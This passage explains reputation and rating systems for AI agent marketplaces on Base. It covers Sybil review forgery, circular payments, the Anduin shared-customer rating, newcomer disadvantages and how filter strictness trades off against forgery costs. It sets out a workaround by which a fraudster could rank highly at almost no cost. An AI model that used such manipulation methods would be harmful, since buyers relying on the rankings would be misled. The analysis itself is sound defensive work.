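Limiting each address to a few reviews per agent would stop only the crudest forgeries. It would prevent the repeated reviews that Xiong and colleagues found on Base, where a single reviewer made as many as 1,181 entries about the same agent, but it would not stop the 80 wallets that each reviewed ten agents once.

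### Ratings from payments and shared customers

Ranking agents by sales instead of reviews would reward a principal for paying itself, because payments can be circular too. On 4 December 2025, a payment service on Base recorded 2,544 payments worth $103,687. Shen and colleagues found that many recipients split the money they received and passed on at least 95% of it, so at least 42% of the day's volume was the same money counted again.

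The rating system in *Anduin*, by researchers at Circle, therefore counts payments only if they connect to a provider that the buyer already uses. It works in four steps:

1. List the providers that the buyer has paid.
2. Find the other customers of those providers.
3. List the other providers that these customers have paid. These are the candidates.
4. Score each candidate by how much money connects it to the buyer through shared customers.

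In one version, the score of candidate $p'$ for buyer $b$ is

$$\text{score}(b,p') = \sum_{b'} \min\Bigl(\sum_{p}\min\bigl(w(b,p),\,w(b',p)\bigr),\; w(b',p')\Bigr)$$

where $w$ is the amount that a buyer has paid a provider. The inner sum runs over the providers $p$ that $b$ already uses, and the outer sum over the customers $b'$ who share at least one of them.

Suppose the buyer has paid a translation agent $4. One other customer has paid that agent $8 and the candidate $8, and another has paid each of them $1. The first customer contributes $4, because the buyer's own spending caps the contribution, and the second contributes $1, so the candidate scores 5. The paper's amplified rating variant multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of shared customers, which is two here, and lets customers with larger purchases use the extra allowance, so the candidate scores 8.

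To fake this score, a principal needs Sybil customers (fake identities it controls) that have really paid the buyer's existing providers. The principal gets back what these customers pay its own agent but loses what they pay the other providers. The researchers prove that if a principal spends $m$ dollars on other providers, its agent's score can't exceed $m$, however many identities it creates.

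They tested the system on 66.1 million x402 payments, worth only $6.1 million in total, made from 23 March to 26 August 2026. Using the 90 days of payments up to 21 June, they tried to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next, and calculated how much a fraudster would have to spend to rank highly for all 813.

| Ranking method | Buyer's actual next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top five |
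|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

The amplified rating predicts about as well as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Reaching first place costs a fifth of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent, but reaching the top five costs only 4%. A fraudster could also target only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612. Ranking first for that buyer would cost $291.

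The proof assumes that the fraudster doesn't run any provider that the buyer already uses. A fraudster may be able to violate this assumption easily in a market where the median payment is one cent. It could run an honest one-cent data service, wait until many buyers have used it, and then have its Sybil customers pay that service. The money would return to the fraudster, and its second, dishonest agent would rise in those buyers' rankings at almost no cost.

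The test also measures whether the system predicts purchases, not whether the chosen provider behaved well. About half of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, and the record doesn't show whether those buyers were satisfied or didn't return because they were disappointed.

### Who stays unrated

This protection disadvantages newcomers, which have no score before their first sale. Even after that sale, a new provider has a score only for buyers who share another provider with its first customer. If that customer uses no other provider, the sale doesn't help.

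The test was stricter still and considered only providers with at least two customers. The 90-day window had 3,649 of these, compared with 50,390 providers in the full dataset. The average buyer had 381 candidates, so even a provider that qualified was, on average, not a candidate for about nine buyers in ten. New buyers have the reverse problem, because a buyer without any payments gets no ratings.

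Limiting how far back the system looks makes this worse. The candidates included the provider that a buyer went on to choose 91% of the time with 90 days of payments, but only 70% of the time with 15 days. An agent that sells only occasionally could drop out of the rankings between sales and have to start again.

An honest newcomer could gain a starting reputation the way a fraudster does, by buying from established providers and then from itself. This would work like an entry fee paid to its competitors. In AgentValve, Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of payment network to limit how much buyers can lose to a fraudster, rather than to rank providers.

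### Stricter filters and longer waits

Any rule that rejects forged reviews will also reject some genuine ones, so honest newcomers wait longer for a score. Suppose an agent needs $K$ accepted reviews before buyers treat it as established. An honest newcomer gets $\lambda$ genuine reviews a day, and the filter accepts a share $h$ of genuine reviews and a share $f$ of forged ones. Each attempt at forgery costs $c$, and each day as a newcomer costs $D$ in lost earnings. The honest newcomer then waits $K/(\lambda h)$ days, while a forger spends $Kc/f$ to skip that wait. Forgery stops paying when

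$$c \ge \frac{D}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{f}{h}$$

$K$ drops out because requiring more reviews makes forgery more expensive but also makes honest newcomers wait longer, which gives a forger more to gain. The filter helps only by lowering $f/h$, which means distinguishing forged reviews from genuine ones more accurately.

With $K=10$, one genuine review a day, an earnings gap of $8 a day and the fee on Base, three invented filters compare as follows:

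| Filter | Genuine accepted | Forged accepted | Honest newcomer's wait | Cost of forging ten accepted reviews | Earnings the forger gains | Cost per attempt that would deter forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10 days | $0.03 | $80 | $8.00 |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 12.5 days | $0.14 | $100 | $2.00 |
| Strict | 10% | 1% | 100 days | $2.70 | $800 | $0.80 |

The strict filter makes forgery a hundred times as expensive, but a forger still gains $800 for $2.70. At these fees, no plausible filter would deter forgery on its own. If the registry accepted reviews only after a $10 sale with a 10% marketplace commission, each attempt would cost at least $1. That would deter forgery under the strict filter but not under the moderate one, and honest newcomers would still have to wait 100 days.

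The wait could be longer than the table suggests, because unrated agents may not get a job every day. Filters also tend to reject a larger share of newcomers' genuine reviews. An established agent's clients have probably bought from other agents and have a payment history, while a newcomer's first clients may be new themselves, with new wallets funded from an exchange. A rule that accepts 80% of genuine reviews overall may therefore accept far fewer of a newcomer's.

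A marketplace can partly avoid the tradeoff between filtering out forged reviews and making newcomers wait if it chooses the reviewers itself. Suppose it assigns a newcomer's first jobs at random among willing clients, and the agent's principal secretly controls 5% of those clients. On average, one review in twenty will be forged. The marketplace can accept all of these reviews, so the newcomer doesn't have to wait longer. This works only if the marketplace knows enough about its clients to stop the principal from signing up hundreds of them.

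A registry that can't choose reviewers can still show what its filter removed. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the default summary should count feedback with evidence of an interaction separately from feedback without it. A buyer who sees "12 reviews, none from a confirmed client" would know to treat the agent as unknown, but wouldn't know this from an average score of 98.
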